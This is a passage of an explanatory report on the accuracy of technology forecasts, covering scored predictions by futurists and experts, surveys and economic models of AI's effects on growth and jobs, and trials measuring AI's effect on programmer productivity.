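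Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early, but an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. In Mullins's data, the experts' predicted events that had happened came an average of six years earlier than forecast. That average makes the experts look cautious, but it leaves out 39 of their 58 forecasts, including the most over-optimistic ones, because the events had not happened.

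The two studies differ on whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, but in Mullins's study forecasts for ten years ahead had a hit rate of 34 per cent and those for more than twenty years 36 per cent. Her sample contained no short-range forecasts, and her rule allowed larger errors in longer-range ones, so a forecast for ten years ahead could miss by three years and one for thirty years ahead by nine. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) also reports "respectably high" accuracy for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. Technical forecasts for several decades ahead are therefore not hopeless, at least in a field where governments plan and pay for much of the development.

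### Novelists, futurists and the strictness of the scorer

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein were the best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and they also wrote non-fiction about the future. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score their predictions. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb's researchers went through 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous.

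Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, Clarke was right 47 per cent of the time, Asimov 44 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals gives this comparison:

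| Author | What technology could do | Technology with the economy or culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three predicted technology better than its effects, as Wise had found for Americans of an earlier period. This comparison is more trustworthy than the hit rates because the same people scored both kinds of prediction by the same rules.

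These writers were outsiders to economics, but they knew more about technology than typical non-experts. Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry, Clarke had a degree in physics and mathematics and had proposed communications satellites in 1945, and Heinlein had trained as a naval officer and worked as an engineer.

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, sums it up as not great but not terrible. Dan Luu, the strict scorer who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, thinks Karnofsky is far too generous, and their disagreement comes partly from how they treat near misses. Arb put these in the same category as ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky left the whole category out:

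171 right ÷ (171 right + 218 wrong) = 44%

171 right ÷ (171 right + 218 wrong + 69 ambiguous or near misses) = 37%

Luu counts a near miss as a miss, which alone would put his figure between these two. But he would also throw out many of the predictions that Arb marked as right, because they say only that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend will continue. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

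Individual scoring decisions can be hard to defend. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this right because of autopilots and military command aircraft, then changed it to ambiguous when a reader objected. Arb had promised to pay for corrections, which is a better safeguard than most of these studies have.

The dispute over Kurzweil is also about how much credit his correct predictions deserve. Volunteers who rated his 1999 predictions for 2019 marked 52 per cent of them false, and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. About 12 per cent of the individual ratings were "true". But volunteers rated different predictions and often disagreed, and Luu found that only three of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". Karnofsky still places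 Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", because his predictions were bold and some of the hits were notable. Luu replies that in Luu's own sample the correct predictions were mostly boring, such as the prediction that there would be no great economic collapse.

Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a very poor record for past forecasters would count against that argument. Luu asks whether readers can rely on what a futurist writes. A forecaster whose bold claims came true 40 per cent of the time might meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's.

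Luu also thinks that futurists fail because they apply one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understand, and that people with deep knowledge do better. His main example is Steve Yegge, a software engineer who made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. The contrast is weak evidence, as Luu partly admits, because he took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but chose the successful forecasters from memory. Yegge was also predicting less far ahead than most of the futurists.

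Scoring takes so much work that researchers have examined only a few documents and authors. Language models could make it much easier to score everything a person or magazine ever predicted, which would be the best way to avoid survivorship bias. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested language models on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 found ten of them and gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The sample is tiny, and Spicer had adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. More recent models would probably be more consistent, but people would still have to agree on what counts as a near miss.

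### Experts tested on short-range questions

Studies of old forecasts are limited to those that people happened to write down. In a study that lasted about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock instead asked political experts for probabilities and compared their answers with what later happened. He found that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and that accuracy declined towards chance for events about five years ahead.

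Tetlock then helped run the winning team in a forecasting tournament held by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock's team recruited volunteers and picked out the most accurate, whom he called superforecasters. Their success showed that accuracy on earlier questions can identify good forecasters who have no special credentials.

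Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how well academic experts and non-experts could predict the results of an experiment. They paid nearly 10,000 people to do a simple online task under 18 conditions, which varied the payment or offered another motivation, such as comparison with other workers. They told forecasters the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academics (economists and psychologists), 147 doctoral students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers.

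In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope found that individual academics missed by 8 per cent of the average result. The average of all the academics' forecasts missed by 5 per cent and beat 96 per cent of the individuals. Professors with more citations, higher rank or publications on the kind of motivation in question were no more accurate. Doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. When asked who would forecast best, the academics wrongly expected the most cited researchers to do better and the doctoral students to do worse.

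The academics' advantage over people without economic training depended on the measure. Undergraduates, business students and especially online workers made larger errors when predicting the size of the results, but all three groups were as good as the academics at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics'. The online workers had misjudged how hard people would work in general, which made their numerical predictions less accurate but didn't affect their ranking.

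If something similar holds for technology, an outsider might correctly name the industries that a new machine will change most but badly misjudge how much total output will rise. The experiment can't establish this, because its forecasters knew the results of three conditions and predicted a fourth whose instructions differed by about one paragraph. People forecasting the effects of electricity in 1900 had no such similar cases to work from.

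Selecting forecasters by their record also becomes much harder over long periods. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on part of the forecasts to pick out the top fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the academics by 15 per cent on the rest. Tetlock's volunteers learned within a year whether they had been right. Someone predicting a technology's effects thirty years ahead may learn from only one or two such forecasts in a career. A good short-range record may still be evidence of careful thinking, but no one has shown that it predicts accuracy over decades.

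Averaging forecasts also has a limited benefit, because it cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but not shared ones, such as American forecasters' failure to foresee the productivity boom of the late 1990s.

### Combining two kinds of expert

Together, these studies give little reason to expect that an expert in a technology will also be good at predicting its use. To address this, Savage and colleagues suggest adding a second group of experts, who know about technology adoption and public policy, and combining the two groups' judgements over several rounds. They note that experts' forecasts of the cost and performance of technologies are often seriously overconfident, because the true value too often falls outside the range the experts gave.

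For example, engineers might estimate how cheap a new kind of battery could become if companies built many factories. The second group would then judge whether customers, regulators and investors would let that happen, and the engineers could revise their estimate in response. Each group's answer depends on the other's because growing sales reduce production costs, which in turn increases sales.

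In the 1940s, the proposal by Savage and colleagues would have brought Hartree together with the managers of the Lyons tea shops. It would help less with mistakes that both groups share, such as the 1840s belief that railway passengers mostly wanted to travel between big cities. Savage and colleagues support the proposal with a pilot study that helped forecasters think systematically about influences outside the technology. It will not be clear whether the approach also makes forecasts more accurate until the technologies have had time to develop.

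## What economists, AI developers and forecasters now predict for AI

Few of the studies that scored old forecasts had asked experts and non-experts the same questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked both groups the same questions about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

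Participants first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent.

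Participants then forecast what they expected to happen to the economy, and what would happen if each scenario came true. The table gives each group's median forecast. Growth is the yearly average for 2025–29 or 2045–49. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Growth, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
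| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

All four groups expected growth by 2030 to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4 per cent, although the average economist thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, lists the economists' reasons in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population and trade wars to offset some of the gains, or thought power stations and data centres would take too long to build.

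Even with rapid AI progress, the economists expected something closer to the computer boom than to a new industrial revolution. Their median forecast for labour productivity growth in 2050 was 4.0 per cent a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent when they did not assume rapid progress. The difference of 1.5 points is about as large as the speed-up after 1995. The economists were very unsure, and the median economist's 80 per cent range for GDP growth under rapid progress ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

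Participation would fall even if AI changed little, because the population is ageing. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2050 forecasts for slow and rapid progress:

(59.2% − 55.0%) × 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

They round this to 10 million lost jobs. The economists expected little of the loss to appear as unemployment, since people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. They forecast an unemployment rate of 5 per cent in 2030, or 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years. Both forecasts use the same official statistic, so anyone can compare them with the actual rate in 2030.

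### Disagreement about AI and about its effects

Forecasters who predict different growth rates may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how a given ability would affect the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of AI's effect, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham concluded that such forecasters disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

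Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their economists. They took the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely the possible outcomes spread, and divided it into four parts. These are the shares for growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
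| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenario | 0.3% |

The last share is tiny because the economists thought the scenario would make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Their median growth forecasts were 2.6 per cent for moderate progress and 3.3 per cent for rapid, so moving from the lower probability to the higher one changes expected growth by only

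(20% − 6.7%) × (3.3 − 2.6) ≈ 0.09 points

Within the rapid scenario, by contrast, the middle half of the economists ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a gap of 1.6 points.

The method slightly favours this result. Karger and colleagues had not asked for separate ranges for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they had to combine the two, and disagreement about which was more likely therefore counts as disagreement about economics. But the median forecasts for the two scenarios are 0.6 points apart, and by a rough calculation, correcting for this would shift only about 2 per cent of the variance.

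Cunningham may still be right about the forecasters he studied. Someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30 per cent growth would raise their growth forecast by almost ten percentage points if they put the probability of rapid progress at 49 per cent instead of 14. Few people with such views took part in the survey.

### Objections to the survey

One of those few was a superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), he reports giving rapid progress a 49 per cent chance and predicting growth of 32 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, in his answers to a similar survey that February. Over twenty years that would make the economy

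1.32^20 ≈ 258

times as large. At 2.5 per cent it would be 1.6 times as large.

He objects that the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so people who accept the same scenario can imagine very different AI systems in 2050. He suspects that many participants assumed progress would stall soon after 2030. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the two scenarios differed for him by only a couple of years. He also doubts that forecasters can separate AI's abilities from its adoption over such long periods, because AI that could run new companies could be adopted without old ones having to reorganise first.

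His last objection is about who took part, since only 30 of the 2,209 people in the AI industry whom the organisers listed completed the survey. He wonders whether the employees who saw the least effect from AI were the most willing to spare the time. The economists were not fully representative either, since only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists the organisers had invited.

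Karger and colleagues accept some of these criticisms. They note that each scenario combined mental abilities with robotics, and that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have led participants to make forecasts closer to past values. In a separate panel in February 2026, participants thought rapid progress was more likely but made almost the same economic forecasts. That fits the finding that most participants saw only a weak link between AI's abilities and growth.

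### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel prize winner, made the best-known sceptical estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. When a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total productivity rises by the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. His calculation over ten years was

gain = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

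= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.71%

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. He based this on ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, a study of the cost of computer vision, and the average saving in two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. He then cut the ten-year total to 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

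A small effect from AI over ten years would not rule out a large one later, since electricity added little to American productivity for decades before the 1920s.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to several of them make a large difference. If AI could affect half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating and the saving was half of the labour cost, the gain would be

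0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.57 ≈ 7.1%

or ten times Acemoglu's figure. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into the same kind of formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, according to Cunningham.

Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. He assumed that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks (0.20 × 0.23) within ten years. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI already assisted 3.35 per cent of American working hours in 2024, and the economists in their study expected about 10 per cent by 2030. The comparison is loose because people can consult AI during an hour of work without automating that work.

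The saving on each task may also be larger than 27 per cent. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work say it cuts the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters. But people are poor judges of this. In a trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but workers may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

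Acemoglu's formula also leaves out new products and faster research. It measures the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so a similar calculation for early computers would have included the savings on payroll processing but not the gains from the internet.

### The case for explosive growth

Some economists think growth could reach 20 or 30 per cent a year if AI could do research as well as ordinary work. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 28 years at 2.5 per cent. Their argument uses a standard model of how technology improves:

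growth of technology = c × research effort ÷ (level of technology)^β

Here c is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. So far, research effort has depended on how many researchers a society could train and pay. If AI does the research, the extra income from better technology can buy more computers to do more research.

Suppose a doubling of technology pays for twice as much research. The growth rate is then multiplied by 2 ÷ 2^β, so it rises if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. This gives

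chips: 2 ÷ 2^0.2 ≈ 1.7

whole economy: 2 ÷ 2^3.1 ≈ 0.2

Growth would therefore accelerate in a field like chips but fade in the economy as a whole, unless better technology let the economy fund much more than twice as much research. That might happen if machines could replace workers completely, because machines could then build more machines and the number of workers would no longer limit output.

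Models that include this possibility predict very fast growth. According to Cunningham, in a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches 18 per cent a year and wages fall by about 85 per cent if AI automates all work within twenty years. Growth reaches 30 per cent in a model from the research group Epoch AI, though the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years. In a separate review, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 per cent if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

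The main counterargument is that research and production consist of many steps, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. If AI made 80 per cent of the work on a new drug instantaneous but clinical trials and other steps took as long as before, the whole project would go only

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5

times as fast. The growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such steps weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their paper output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He thinks this concern about bottlenecks explains much of the gap between economists and AI researchers.

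Jones also worked on a model with much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios in which AI raises American GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent. It doesn't give probabilities for the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

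Very little of this growth comes from faster research. Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas raise labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because physical tasks still slow research. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since they left out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Their result suggests that growth could become extremely fast within a few years without a dramatic speed-up in research, if AI took over ordinary office work quickly enough.

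### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. Ninety-one per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

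In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. These two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about AI, unlike the economists in the earlier survey.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports the growth rates that researchers got by putting people's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median member of the public gave answers that implied growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee gave answers that implied 17.1 per cent. When Karger and colleagues asked a different sample of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4 per cent. The two surveys differ in timing and wording, but the gap is large. Either people do not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model leaves out obstacles that they assume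 exist.

Anthropic's staff are experts in AI and see it earlier than most people, but that does not make them experts on the economy. They also have a financial interest in AI's success.

Other forecasters predict when AI will reach a given ability. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The group, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, originally based such dates on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can handle. In its second-quarter update, the group improved its model and moved its dates only slightly earlier.

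In an older and much larger survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform people at all tasks. The median answer was 2047, according to Karger and colleagues, though the researchers disagreed widely. This is later than the date for an automated coder, but both could be right, because AI could take over programming long before it mastered every other task. Grace and her colleagues also published their survey in 2024, before much of the recent progress.

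### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for comparing AI with earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Better methods can arrive every few months, but firms still have to change their routines, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

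They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but workers used it for at most 3.5 per cent of their working hours.

People who reject the comparison point out that AI reaches users through computers and phones they already own. Much of the lag for electricity came from factories that did not yet have motors or cheap power, and most offices face no such wait for AI. AI companies' sales have also grown very fast. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by around 800 per cent in 2025 and then tripled in one quarter of 2026. The post extrapolates that quarter to growth of about 80 times a year, which repeats the mistake of the telecoms executives who extrapolated from the internet's two best years. Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI, which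 can rise long before their productivity does.

Another objection is that no earlier technology could do research. Computers helped scientists calculate and the internet helped them share results, but people still chose the problems and found the answers. If AI can do this work, past rates of progress may not predict future ones well. We can't test this argument against history. But laboratories and factories have taken time to turn good ideas into products, which supports Jones and Tonetti's point about weak links.

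AI might also shorten the lag by redesigning work. Unlike an electric motor, which could not plan a better factory, AI can write the software that a reorganised office needs, and perhaps run a new company that competes with the old one. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts after adopting the new tools, and the company hired a smaller share of junior technical staff.

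Even at Anthropic, people became the bottleneck. Reading everything their agents wrote would take non-technical employees half of their working week, so staff now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. But Anthropic is a young company that makes the technology it uses, and it resembles a factory designed around electric motors. Most of the economy is made up of firms that are more like an old mill with line shafts still on its ceiling.

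## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth are for 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. A few earlier forecasts by identifiable groups now have known outcomes. They were about what AI would be able to do, how much work it would save, or how many jobs it would remove.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

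Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

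| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a low probability on one of them proves little. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been

domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 1 in 500

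superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

Better language models raised the scores on all four tests, so each group's errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Both groups expected too little of language models.

In a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

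The AI experts' better record may be due as much to optimism as to knowledge. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

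The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to show that it beat the trend rule.

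### A mathematical prize by 2040

The institute now runs a regular panel. In August and September 2025 it asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars.

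AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not, so they were on the right side of the question, but it came 14 years before the deadline. If they had considered it equally likely in every year, their 60 per cent would have implied a chance by then of only

1 − 0.40^(1.2 ÷ 15.3) ≈ 7%

where 1.2 is the number of years that had passed and 15.3 the number allowed.

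The panel does not yet appear to have a published accuracy score. Its eighth round was the first to repeat a question from round one, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeated questions show whether people have changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. An earlier round asked about hiring and share values at technology companies, so some forecasts of economic effects can eventually be scored too.

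### How much time AI saves programmers

The clearest test of a forecast about AI's effect on work is METR's trial of experienced programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each of the 246 tasks. Beforehand, 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts read a description of the trial and predicted its result, and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

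The researchers estimated the effect from

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(time the programmer expected to need without AI) + error

change in time = e^β − 1

The last term before the error allows for some tasks being harder than others. The next table shows what each forecast would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | A two-hour task |
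| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", a 2025 study by METR, compared forecasts with the results of a randomized trial. Economists predicted that AI tools would cut the time programmers took to complete tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers, who were working on code they knew well, predicted 24%. The tools actually increased completion time by 19%, but even after doing the work, the programmers estimated that AI had reduced it by 20%.

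Sixteen people is a small sample, and the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Becker and colleagues put it between 2 and 39 per cent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, gets a range that just includes zero. It also finds that work took 24 per cent more hours with AI when it compares totals in a different way. The forecasts were still wrong, because they predicted a saving of 38 or 39 per cent, which is far outside both ranges.

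The programmers had some idea where AI would help. It did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down most on the tasks where they expected it to save the least. The online workers in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment made a similar error.

Becker and colleagues thought AI did badly partly because the projects were old and very large and the programmers already knew them well. They said that people starting new projects might gain a lot, and that better AI could reverse the result.

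AI may have begun to save programmers time within a year of the first trial. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 per cent for ten of the original programmers and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, and the range for the original group extended to a saving of 38 per cent, about what the experts had forecast for the first trial.

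METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is now redesigning the study.

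In the meantime, METR has turned to surveys, among other methods. In spring 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded (METR 2026). On the version that produced the figure of 2, they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Given the results of that 2025 trial, the survey is better evidence of what workers believe than of what AI has done.

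### From more code to more software

Two studies published in 2026 measured programmers' output rather than their self-reported time savings. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer completed.

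The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. A programmer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. After allowing for anything that affected all programmers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase in output of about 50 per cent to AI, though programmers chose when to start using it. The share of code changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, but each reviewer had twice as many changes to check, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

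The gains came mostly in code begun since 2022, with hardly any in the oldest code. This fits METR's first result, and it resembles the way electric motors helped most in factories designed around them. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so most other companies would probably gain less.

The officer's target was an unusually good forecast because it had a number, a date and a measure. Like Moore's rate for computer chips, it was also a goal that people were working to meet. It covered pull requests, an early stage in making software.

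Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the later stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, comparing more than 100,000 programmers who had adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. These are their estimates for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

| Stage | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
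| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think people hold up the later stages, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output at one stage is

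output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. This is the weak-link effect that Jones and Tonetti describe for the whole economy.

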